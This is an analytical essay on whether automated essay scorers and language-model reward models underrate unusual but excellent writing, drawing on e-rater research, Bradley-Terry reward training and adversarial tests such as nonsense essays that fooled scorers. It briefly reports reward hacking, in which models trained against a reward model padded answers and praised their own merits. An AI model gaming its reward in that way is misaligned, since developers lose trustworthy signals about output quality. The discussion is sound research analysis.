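# Whether reward models penalise unconventional excellence, with evidence from automated essay scoring

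## Essay scorers, reward models and the question they share

Automated essay scoring uses software to predict the grade that human readers would give an essay. Testing companies have relied on it for decades, and writing teachers have objected to it for about as long. In April 2013 the National Council of Teachers of English, a US professional association, published a formal statement of the objection, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. It says that computers cannot recognise or judge the qualities people most associate with good writing, including innovative style, humour and irony. If that is right, a pupil who writes something strange and very good may get less credit than one who writes something standard and equally good.

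Reward models raise the same worry. A reward model is a program trained on judgements of a language model's answers so that it can score new ones, and developers use those scores to train the language model. It is still unclear whether reward models undervalue unusual work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) concluded that training on preferences teaches a model to detect errors more than to recognise creative quality, and *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes cases where some reward models missed high quality in literary writing. Researchers have been arguing about essay scorers since the 1960s, so that research is a natural place to look for evidence. How far it applies to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of software are.

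### How essay scorers work

Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher who remembered long weekends of marking, was at the University of Connecticut when he built the first essay scorer. His 1966 demonstration used 276 high-school essays and 32 measurable features (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*). The best prediction from a weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.65 with the average human grade (this is called the multiple correlation, and 1 would be perfect). Its square gives the share of the variation in grades that the features accounted for, a little over 40%.

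Page called the qualities that matter to a reader "trins", for intrinsic, and the things a computer could count in their place "proxes", for approximations. He measured only the proxes, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which stood in for aptness of word choice. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) lists 30 proxes for a set of 272 essays, with a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the grade. The best single predictors were the spread of word lengths (a correlation of 0.53) and the average word length (0.51). Apostrophes and words from a list of common vocabulary were associated with lower grades. The program largely ignored word order.

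It still worked surprisingly well. Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade another 138. The program's grades correlated with those of four teachers at between 0.48 and 0.53, while the teachers' grades correlated with one another at between 0.44 and 0.61.

Page also anticipated the teachers' objection. "What about the gifted student who is off-beat and original?" he asked in 1966. His answer, in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani's summary, was that originality is subjective, so such a student would fare little worse with a computer than with an average human reader, and that programmers could add measures of originality once research had found some. He then had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays for creativity and four other traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. They agreed less about creativity than about any other trait. The same 30 proxes predicted their pooled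 creativity ratings with a multiple correlation of 0.71, roughly as well as they predicted ratings of ideas or style. After Page corrected for chance and for the teachers' disagreement, creativity tied with ideas as the best-predicted trait. He attributed the difficulty with creativity to the human judges.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a computer cannot assess creativity at all, but it is much weaker evidence that a program would score an unconventional student fairly. A correlation over 256 school essays shows how well the counts rank the whole set, and a program could misjudge three or four brilliant, unusual essays without changing it much. The correction also treats disagreement among teachers as noise, although good readers may have good reasons to disagree about a strange essay. Despite the promised measures of originality, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who both worked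 for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), wrote in 2020 that they knew of no scoring system in operation that specifically assessed originality.

ETS has used its e-rater program since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of error or weakness in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure structure, two measure how rare and long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays. To score an essay, the program puts each feature on a common scale, multiplies it by a fixed weight, adds up the results and rescales the total to fit the grading range. The weights can come from a regression on human grades or from expert judgement.

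Some of these features directly affect how unusual work is scored. The organisation feature measures how far an essay falls short of a five-paragraph pattern with an introduction, three main points, a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point does not raise the feature's value. An essay that makes its whole case through one extended story would probably lose marks here, however good the story. Organisation and development generally carried the largest weights in Attali and Burstein's models.

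The vocabulary comparison is more elaborate. ETS takes a sample of essays that human readers have already graded, and for each grade from 1 to 6 the program builds a profile of the words in them. Within a profile, each word has the weight

(F / MaxF) × log(N / n)

where F is how often the word occurs at that grade, MaxF is the count for the most frequent word there, N is the number of essays in the whole sample and n is the number that contain the word. A word therefore counts for more if it is frequent at that grade and rare across the sample. The program makes a similar profile of the new essay and computes its cosine with each of the six, a measure of similarity that is 0 when two profiles have no weighted words in common and 1 when they have the same words in the same proportions. One feature records which grade gives the best match. The other records how close the match is with the top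 grade.

This relies on Attali and Burstein's stated assumption that good essays "resemble each other in their word choice". A superb essay that approaches the topic as no other essay does breaks that assumption, so it scores lower on the match with the top grade. But the effect on the total score is limited, because the two vocabulary features made up about 15% of the total weight on average, and models without them agreed with human readers about equally well. E-rater also has filters that withhold scores from essays they flag as anomalous, and on the Graduate Management Admission Test a human reader graded every essay alongside the program.

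Other designs relied more on similarity between essays. In Shermis and Burstein's handbook *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), Leah Larkey and Bruce Croft describe a method that finds the 45 to 90 graded essays most similar to a new one (the number depends on the topic) and gives the new essay their average grade, with more weight on the most similar. It does this even when none of the graded essays is much like the new one.

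Later systems replaced hand-picked features with neural networks that learned their own from graded essays. Researchers then turned to language models, which they either trained further on graded essays or prompted with a marking guide. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested prompting with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Agreement with human graders was fairly weak. The models gave higher scores than people did to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer ones with small errors, which differs from the old complaint that computers simply reward length. Li and Ng (2024) complain in *Automated Essay Scoring* that much of the field's effort has gone into beating earlier systems on one standard dataset. A better average on that dataset need not mean better scoring of rare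 essays.

### How a reward model works

Developers usually make a reward model out of a language model. They add an output that gives a single number and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, usually read it at the end of the answer. They train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The judge may be a human annotator or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model.

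A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose two poems answer the same request and the reward model gives them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick the higher-scoring poem about 73% of the time. The training procedure, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes out in full, adjusts the network to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the higher-scoring poem and 1.31 if the judge picked the other. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and, with enough such choices,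 reverses their order.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measure of anything. The gap shows how reliably judges choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If a magnificent poem beats a competent one in 73 of 100 comparisons, and a slightly tidier email beats its rival equally often, the gap is the same for both pairs.

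Researchers also ask language models to grade or compare texts directly, with or without special training for the task. A language model used this way is a model judge. The term "learned scorer" covers essay scorers, reward models and model judges.

### What would count as a penalty

Unconventional excellence is work that is unlike most of the scorer's training material and that qualified readers rate very highly. The second condition excludes essays that are unusual because their writers lost track of what they were saying. Low scores for those essays are fair. What counts as unconventional depends on the scorer's training material, since a sonnet may be rare among school essays but ordinary in a collection of poems.

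Now take the error on a piece of work to be the scorer's grade minus the grade from qualified readers. The penalty compares two such errors:

penalty = (error on unusual excellent work) − (error on conventional excellent work)

A negative result means that unusual work scored lower than equally good conventional work. Suppose readers give both kinds of essay a 6, and a program gives the conventional ones 5.5 on average and the unusual ones 4.8. The errors are −0.5 and −1.2, so the penalty is the difference, −0.7 grades.

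The subtraction is there because a scorer can misjudge excellent work in several other ways. Each invented scorer below has one fault.

| Scorer's fault | Unusual, excellent (readers give 6) | Conventional, excellent (readers give 6) | Conventional, poor (readers give 2) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General severity | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Compression | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Inflated scores for poor conventional work | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
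| Penalty for unusual work | 5 | 6 | 2 | −1 |

Severity takes the same amount off every score. Compression tends to place both good and bad work too near the average. A compressing scorer therefore underrates excellent unusual work, but it does the same to excellent conventional work, so the unusualness is not the cause. Compression is a common by-product of regression. Attali and Burstein point out that regression produces scores with less spread than the human grades it predicts, and that the narrower spread generally raises agreement with human readers. They still rescaled e-rater's scores to match the human spread.

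Compression can also look like a penalty for unconventionality when the essays a study compares differ in quality. For example, a program's only fault might be that it moves every grade halfway towards an average of 3.5. If the unusual essays deserve a 6 and the conventional ones a 5, the errors are −1.25 and −0.75, and the calculation shows a half-grade penalty where none exists. The result means little unless qualified readers judge the two groups equally good.

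Critics of automated essay scoring have found inflated scores the easiest fault to demonstrate. The bibliography attached to the NCTE statement describes a newspaper reporter, Scott Elliott, who in 2011 sent e-rater his best effort and an essay with long paragraphs and bureaucratic vocabulary, filled with nonsense about green swamp toads. An English teacher gave the good essay 6+ and the nonsense 1, while e-rater gave them 5 and 6. The nonsense therefore scored five points too high. The good essay scored about one point too low, which could reflect a penalty for unconventional writing, general severity, compression of the score range, or chance. Nobody can tell which without an equally good conventional essay for comparison.

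The same definition works for reward models, except that a test has to compare answers to the same prompt because reward scores have no fixed zero. If qualified readers split evenly between an unusual excellent answer and a conventional excellent one, the two should receive equal rewards, and any lead for the conventional answer is the penalty. A test that compares unusual excellent work with poor conventional work cannot isolate this penalty, because the poor answer could win if the reward model underrated the unusual answer or overrated the conventional one.

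All this assumes that qualified readers exist and that researchers can find them. Page, in his chapter for Shermis and Burstein, assumed that human judges define the true quality of an essay, and observed that testing programmes drop judges whose grades correlate poorly with everyone else's. He conceded that the dropped judge may be the only "really qualified" one. If so, a study that uses ordinary graders as its standard will miss any penalty that both the graders and the machine impose.

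### What carries over and what does not

Essay scorers and reward models have the same basic design. Developers collect human judgements of a sample of texts, then fit a statistical model to predict those judgements from the texts. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) quotes Michael Williamson's definition of automated scoring as the use of algorithms "to simulate holistic ratings of student writing". With "a language model's answers" in place of "student writing", the definition describes a reward model quite well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as predicting how close a text is to the preferred texts in the training comparisons, which resembles the way e-rater compares an essay with top-grade essays. Any argument that this design alone penalises unconventional excellence, for example because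 the sample contains few texts that are both excellent and unconventional, therefore applies to both.

Essay scorers and reward models use very different features. E-rater had ten, in a list anyone could read, and irony was not among them. A reward model starts from a network already trained on an enormous amount of text, including jokes and experimental fiction, so the teachers' complaint that computers rely on crude counts does not apply to it. But its score may not reward everything the network can represent, and the network can also introduce biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from the language model they were built on somewhat higher than other reward models do, a bias that Page's 30 counts could not have because they were not built on a language model.

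The amount of training data also differs. Developers of older essay scorers typically worked with a few hundred graded essays on a single topic. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled 43,827 pairs of stories to train reward models for creative writing alone. A larger sample should contain more unusual work, which helps, but unusual work may still make up no larger a share of the total.

Essay scorers and reward models also learn from different readers. Essay scorers imitate trained graders who apply a written marking guide to one essay at a time. The story pairs came from Reddit, and *Beyond Correctness* objects to treating its users' votes as a measure of literary quality. Other preference data come from annotators who, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning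 For Economics* (2026), pooling many such people's choices produces a score that depends on who took part and how the method combined their choices, rather than a neutral human preference. Someone who reads stories on Reddit for pleasure has no marking guide to apply and may well like a surprise, so these readers are not necessarily harder on unusual work than examiners are.

Essay scorers and reward models differ most in how their scores affect later writing. An essay scorer influences later writing through pupils who work out what earns high marks. *Essay Grading Goes Digital* (Manzo, 2017) reports that a class of seventh-graders in Irvine, California, noticed that predictable words and phrases earned good grades whatever the quality of the paper. They called this "schmoozing". With a reward model, this adaptation is automatic, because the training procedure scores the language model's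 outputs and makes the kinds that score well more likely. A penalty on unusual writing would therefore make the model produce it less often.

Training against a reward model quickly exposes faults in its score. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a creative-writing model trained against an ordinary reward model with one that had only imitated example answers. The first model's answers were 1.5 times as long and contained more than three times as much needless explanation of their own merits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the faults that its procedure caught in stories during this kind of training. By the tenth training step, these included dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself.

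## Why a scorer trained on average judgements could underrate rare good work

A learned scorer can underrate a strange and excellent text even if nobody who built it or graded its training essays disliked strangeness. Developers usually fit an essay scorer by minimising its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its scores and the readers' grades. Uto (2026) points out in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that this is equivalent to estimating the expected grade given the essay. A scorer that uses a limited set of features cannot distinguish essays with the same features, so in practice it estimates the average grade of the essays that share them.

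Suppose ten essays have identical features, and readers give nine of them a 4 and one a 6. The program must give all ten the same score. The total squared error is lowest, at 3.6, when that score is 4.2. A score of 6 would be right for the best essay but would raise the total to 36, so a program trained to minimise squared error gives that essay 4.2.

Uto follows classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in testing, and defines an essay's true score as the average grade from a whole population of readers. This definition means the average grade can never be wrong, even for a strange essay. To allow for such errors, let Q be the grade that qualified readers would give, and suppose for now that the training grades match Q on average.

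### Compression

Let m be the average grade, and let R² be the share of the variation in true quality that the program's features account for. If the features relate to quality in a straight line, the program with the lowest squared error gives essays of quality Q an average score of

m + R²(Q − m)

The features work like an imprecise measurement of quality. Excellent essays are rarer than good ones, so a reading of 5.5 comes more often from a slightly weaker essay whose reading is too high than from a better essay whose reading is too low. The best prediction therefore moves every reading towards the average, keeping only the fraction R² of its distance from the average.

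If the mean quality m is 3.5, the standard deviation of quality is 1 and R² is 0.6, an essay worth 5.5 gets 4.7 on average, and one worth 1.5 gets 2.3. The mean squared error is 0.40. An R² of 0.6 would be respectable, since Page's 30 counts explained about half the variation in grades.

Psychometricians have used this kind of adjustment since at least the 1940s. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, warns that the straight-line assumption conflicts with some standard assumptions of classical test theory. One of those is that a person's errors average out to zero, but here a writer who always produces essays worth 5.5 loses 0.8 on average, however many essays the program scores.

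A conventional essay worth 5.5 loses just as many points, so this effect alone does not penalise unusual writing. Developers can reverse much of the loss by stretching the scores, as ETS does with e-rater scores. In the example, stretching them to match the spread of true quality would raise the score of the essay worth 5.5 from 4.7 to about 5.05, and would increase the mean squared error only from 0.40 to 0.45.

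Human raters also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, lists this "scale shrinkage" among their common faults and warns that programs can inherit raters' biases. The same pattern appears in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), which compared grades from Gemma, an open-weight language model, with ETS's own on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Gemma put 27.0% of the high-band essays and 42.3% of the low-band ones in the middle band. Those two figures slightly overstate the compression, because with three bands an error can only move a high essay down or a low essay up. But Gemma also put 60.1% of all essays in the middle band, against 54.3% for ETS, which is harder to explain by random error.

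### When the features miss what is good about unusual work

Compression penalises good unusual essays if the features carry less information about unusual essays than about conventional ones. Zhang wrote in 2013 that the automated essay scorers of the time could not directly assess creativity, argument or awareness of an audience, while trained readers could appreciate an artistic or ironic style. Suppose the features account for only 20% of the variation in quality among unusual essays (R² = 0.2). The formula then gives an unusual essay worth 5.5 a score of 3.9. An equally good conventional essay still gets 4.7, so the penalty is 0.8 points.

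A program can apply a different R² to unusual essays only if it can distinguish them from the rest and has learned from its training sample that its features are a poor guide to their merit. A neural network might manage that, but a program with fixed weights, like e-rater, cannot. Its average score for these essays would fall to 3.9 only if the features missed part of their merit, for example by capturing only a third of their lead over the average essay. If the features overrated these essays as often as they underrated them, the average would still be 4.7, but the errors in individual scores would be larger. The teachers' complaint that a computer cannot recognise irony is about missed merit, so it does point towards a penalty.

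Stretching the scores to correct for compression makes this penalty larger. It raises the conventional essay from 4.7 to 5.05 but the unusual one only from 3.9 to 4.02, so the gap grows from 0.8 to about 1.03. A developer who makes this correction could therefore put unusual work at a greater disadvantage to conventional work, even while making every excellent essay's score more accurate. Bad unusual essays benefit from the same lack of information. One worth 1.5 gets 3.1, while a conventional essay of the same quality gets 2.3.

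Neural networks can drift towards the average without being designed to. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. The outputs tended to approach a constant, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a scorer trained on squared error, that guess is the average grade. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the output depended mostly on constants learned in training. All but one of their datasets consisted of images (the exception was Amazon reviews), and the drift did not occur in some cases, such as with inputs designed to fool the network. The result therefore only suggests that essay scorers might drift in the same way.

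The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models depends only on the differences between rewards, so it does not determine whether an unfamiliar answer's default reward is above or below the rewards of familiar answers.

### Base rates

Now suppose that unusual essays are worse than conventional ones on average. That is plausible in a school examination, where many unusual essays come from pupils who misread the question or ran out of time. If unusual essays average 2.5, the best prediction pulls their scores towards 2.5 instead of 3.5. The essay worth 5.5 now gets 2.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.1.

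Pulling unusual essays towards their own lower average reduces the total error. If the program pulled them towards 3.5 instead, every one of their scores would be 0.8 higher. The square of the excellent essay's average shortfall would drop from 5.76 to 2.56, but the mean squared error across all unusual essays would rise from 0.80 to 1.44, assuming that their quality also has a standard deviation of 1. If quality followed a bell curve, only about one in 740 unusual essays would be worth 5.5 or more, so the gains on those essays would hardly affect the average.

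This is still unfair to the writer of the good essay, which loses 0.8 because other people wrote bad essays that resemble it in some measurable way. Testing researchers have studied this problem for demographic groups. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) observe that the best linear prediction raises a fairness issue if it affects groups differently than a more direct estimate of the true score does. They add a penalty to the fitting procedure to discourage such differences. Their fuller report, *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), found the penalty effective on three assessments, including TOEFL and the Graduate Record Examination. To protect unusual essays in this way, a developer would first need to know which essays were unusual, and testing programmes do not ordinarily record that.

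### How good overall agreement hides the error

Suppose one essay in 200 is unusual and worth 5.5, and the program gives such essays 3.1 on average instead of 4.7. The square of the average shortfall rises from 0.64 to 5.76. Spread over 200 essays, this adds about 0.026 to the mean squared error, raising it from 0.40 to roughly 0.43.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the agreement statistic that researchers usually report, also barely changes. It measures agreement between two raters and counts large disagreements more heavily; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Uto gives an approximation that uses only the correlation, averages and spreads of the two sets of scores. By that approximation, kappa in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.73.

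Noise in human grades can easily hide a change of that size. Uto simulated pairs of readers grading essays from 0 to 10. In one run, each reader's errors had a standard deviation of 2, and the two readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68. A program that gave every essay its true score would have reached a kappa of only 0.89 against the readers' average. A program could score well above 0.68 while misjudging every brilliant but unconventional essay.

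### When most labellers disagree with the best ones

The discussion so far has covered training grades that are right on average. Disagreement among readers creates a further problem for reward models, because the usual training method pools everyone's choices.

Suppose 10% of labellers are expert readers who prefer an unusual answer to a conventional one 90% of the time, and the other 90% of labellers prefer it 40% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the unusual answer's reward is then about 0.20 lower than the conventional one's. A reward model fitted to the experts alone would have put it 2.20 higher. Even if the experts chose the unusual answer every time, the pooled rate would reach only 46%, and it would still score lower. A gap of 0.20 is small, but training against the reward model can amplify it.

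*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the labeller's identity as "hidden context", because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

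Essay scorers trained on numerical grades are less prone to this problem. Suppose 40% of readers give an unusual essay a 6 and 60% give it a 3, while everyone gives a conventional essay a 4. The unusual essay has the higher average, 4.2, but it loses 60% of comparisons with the conventional one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical ratings recovers the average rating, while learning from comparisons can rank items quite differently.

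With unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, that order follows the Borda count, an old voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define an answer's Borda score as the probability that a random reader prefers it to a random rival. They repeat a classic criticism that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

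An answer's reward can also depend on which other answers it is compared with. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the standard answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that these can change Bradley-Terry rewards. For example, suppose readers prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one 55% of the time, the unusual answer to a weak one 90% of the time, and the conventional answer to the weak one 70% of the time. With one answer of each kind, and an answer's comparison with itself counted as a tie, the Borda scores (average win rates) are 62% for the unusual answer and 58% for the conventional one. With eight copies of the conventional answer, the scores are 50% and 52.5%, so the order reverses although readers' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but its result depends on how the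 developer measures similarity.

Developers often reduce several labellers' choices to a majority vote, which discards more of the minority's opinion. If three random labellers vote on each pair in the expert example, the unusual answer wins the majority about 42.5% of the time, and the reward gap widens from −0.20 to −0.30. The gap may be wider in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar gaps for pairs that divide labellers and pairs on which they strongly agree, even when trained on every labeller's choice.

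Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a common type of comparison can outweigh a rare one. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how often they occur or whether unusual writing is especially affected.

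### Deliberate caution about uncertain answers

Developers can also lower rewards on purpose where a reward model is uncertain. During training, a language model may come upon answers that the reward model overrates, and some of those will be unlike anything in the preference data. One precaution is to train several reward models and use

adjusted reward = average reward − k × standard deviation

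where the standard deviation measures how much the reward models disagree and k sets how cautious the developer wants to be. Suppose a conventional and an unusual answer both have an average reward of 2, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. If k is 1, their adjusted rewards are 1.8 and 1.0. The unusual answer loses by 0.8 even though its average reward was exactly as high.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related method. Their model estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer, and a cautious developer can score the answer by the lower part of that range. They trained the model on some comparisons made for helpfulness and others made for avoiding harm. Cautious scoring greatly reduced how often the model gave the higher reward to "jailbroken" answers, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request it should refuse. It worked because those answers rated well on helpfulness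 but badly on harmlessness, which widened their range of rewards. A poem that divides its readers could also have a wide range, and so lose reward for a reason unrelated to safety.

This is another form of the base-rate argument. If most strange answers with high rewards are mistakes, the deduction prevents more harm than it causes, but it also lowers the score of the occasional excellent answer.

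In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) restrain extreme rewards by pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. Accuracy on complex preference tasks rose by more than 5%, and a chatbot trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter while winning more comparisons. The method also restrains extreme rewards for conventional answers, so it resembles compression more than a deduction for uncertainty.

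### Reasons the penalty might not appear

Each step depends on an assumption that could be false for a particular scorer. For example, neural networks don't always drift towards the average. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that a common type of network continues its last straight-line trend indefinitely beyond the training data. If such a network had learned from ordinary stories that vivid detail is good, it might give an extraordinarily vivid story a higher reward than any story in its training set. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings if the kind of unfamiliarity matters. A text with much more of a familiar virtue could score very high, while the score of a text whose virtue is itself unfamiliar would drift towards the average.

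Some scorers directly reward one kind of unusualness. Rare words can help an essay's e-rater score, and Zhang notes that test-takers may try to raise theirs with complicated words. But Attali and Burstein write that e-rater looks for grammatical errors by searching for pairs of adjacent words or parts of speech that occur much less often than expected in a large collection of edited text. Dylan Thomas's phrase "a grief ago" could therefore lose marks for its unusual combination of words, even though each word is common.

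Better features would weaken most of the argument. If a scorer's features accounted for 90% of the variation in quality among unusual essays, the unusual essay worth 5.5 would get 5.2 even with a group average of 2.5, more than the 4.7 for an equally good conventional essay. A scorer built on a large language model may have such features.

Unusual work could also be better on average than conventional work. In a collection of published stories, the writers who abandon the standard form may be the most skilled. If unusual texts averaged 4.5, an unusual text worth 5.5 would score 4.7 even with an R² of 0.2, the same as a conventional text of equal quality.

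### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in what they predict for bad unusual work. In the table, conventional essays worth 5.5 and 1.5 score 4.7 and 2.3, as before. The sizes of the deduction and the bonus are invented.

| Explanation | Unusual essay worth 5.5 | Unusual essay worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Features carry less information about unusual essays | 3.9 | 3.1 |
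| Unusual essays are worse on average | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Less information and a lower average | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Deduction of 0.5 for uncertainty | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for rare words | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Studying only excellent essays could show that a penalty exists, but its cause would be hard to identify. If bad unusual essays score too high while good ones score too low, the scorer's features are probably missing something, and better features should reduce the penalty. If all unusual essays score somewhat too low, the cause could be either their low average score in the training sample or a deliberate deduction. Adding good unusual essays to the sample should shrink the effect of the low average, and setting k to zero should remove the deduction.

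If the penalty instead came from pooling readers' judgements, the reward model would match its ordinary labellers quite well, and the penalty would appear only when its scores were compared with expert readers' judgements. Retraining on the experts' choices should then reduce it. But if the experts also prefer familiar text to unfamiliar text of equal quality (typicality bias), retraining would teach the reward model that bias too.

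## Experiments that tried to make essay scorers fail

ETS researchers tried to make e-rater fail while the organisation was considering it for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools. Critics had said that a computer could not tell an exceptional essay from one that was correct but ordinary. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested this claim by inviting people to write essays that the program would score too high or too low.

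### Essays written to mislead e-rater

Twenty-seven people wrote essays for Powers and colleagues, including linguistics professors, students and specialists in writing assessment from ETS. They had a description of how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it looked for. Each writer was asked to answer two GRE questions twice, once with an essay that e-rater would overrate and once with one that it would underrate. Two trained readers graded the 63 submitted essays from 1 to 6 using the normal GRE criteria. The readers knew the general aim of the study but not what each writer intended.

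According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, the two readers were within one point of each other on 92% of the misleading essays, but e-rater was within one point of a reader on only about 65%. In a companion study of ordinary GRE essays, the figures were 99% for two readers and 93% for e-rater and a reader. Agreement on the misleading essays was therefore slightly lower between readers and much lower between e-rater and a reader.

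The writers predicted the direction of e-rater's error for 54 of the essays. This table compares e-rater's score with the average of the two readers' grades.

| Error in the predicted direction | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 points | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No error, or an error the other way | 4 | 14 |
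| Total | 30 | 24 |

E-rater overrated 20 of the 30 essays by at least a point, but underrated only 6 of the 24 by that much. The half-point errors mean little, because e-rater is half a point from the two readers' average whenever they differ by one point and it agrees with one of them.

Luck could explain the 10 underrated essays, but it is a very poor explanation for the 26 overrated essays out of 30. If the writers' tricks had made no difference and e-rater had erred equally often in both directions, it would still have scored a little under half of the essays too low.

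The three essays that lost two points are better evidence of a penalty. On ordinary essays, e-rater's score was two or more points above or below a reader's only 7% of the time. In this study, it scored 3 of 24 essays, or 12.5%, two points too low. But three essays are very few, and compression could explain part of the loss, since Wendler and Bridgeman note that the e-rater of that time gave fewer very high and very low scores than human readers did. Also, nobody wrote equally good conventional essays for comparison. The study makes it plausible that e-rater penalised some unconventional essays, but it does not show how often this happened in real examinations.

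The annotated bibliography from the NCTE says the underrated essays had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Both traits fit the idea that a program's features miss some of the merit in unusual work. A program that looks for cue words cannot credit a transition that works without them, and an allusion may bring in words with no obvious connection to the topic. The same bibliography says that some of the essays that received a 6 from e-rater and very low grades from readers repeated whole paragraphs. Others used key phrases from the question but agreed with it when the task was to analyse it.

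Part of the imbalance arises because writing a bad essay on purpose is easy, but a writer who wants e-rater to underrate an essay first has to write a good one. The readers' grades averaged only about 3.2 across all 63 essays, so probably few of the essays were excellent. An essay that readers give a 3 can lose at most two points on this scale, while one that they give a 1 can gain five. The study therefore tested for inflated scores much more thoroughly than for penalties.

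E-rater has also changed a great deal since 2001. ETS added filters that detect the kind of repetition that produced the largest errors, and sends the essays they flag to human readers. The study's figures describe an early version of one program, so they can't be taken as error rates for essay scorers in general.

### Nonsense with a polished surface

The best-known attack on essay scorers used meaningless essays. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes a program that he and three undergraduates built in 2014 to turn one to three keywords into an essay of fluent gibberish. After four weekly meetings, they had a version whose essays received high scores from all four scoring programs they could access.

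Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website where ETS used e-rater to score GRE answers. Every essay got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6, the top score. One of those 16 includes the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Perelman compares e-rater's features to full bookshelves in a stranger's house, which usually mean that the owner reads a lot but could also have been filled by an interior decorator who buys books by the foot.

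ETS confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 nonsense essays in response to 100 questions from five examination tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none of its warnings went off. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on most of the tasks, but the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

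These essays were also extremely unusual. Their values on e-rater's measure of sophisticated vocabulary did not overlap with those of real essays that had received similar scores. Cahill and colleagues suggest that e-rater still scored them highly because it uses the value of each feature without checking whether that value is normal. Because the total is a weighted sum, it can keep rising even when a text has far more rare words than any normal essay. A text therefore loses marks for having little of what the features count, but not merely for being unusual.

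Perelman repeats a report that Mark Shermis, a prominent advocate of automated scoring, put Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early essay scorers and got only 2s and 3s. The speech is 271 words long, and Perelman presents the result as evidence that length affects scores. The scorers may have penalised a writer whose strength is brevity, but a dull speech of 271 words might have scored just as badly. The low scores could also partly reflect a mismatch with the task, since Lincoln was not answering an examination question.

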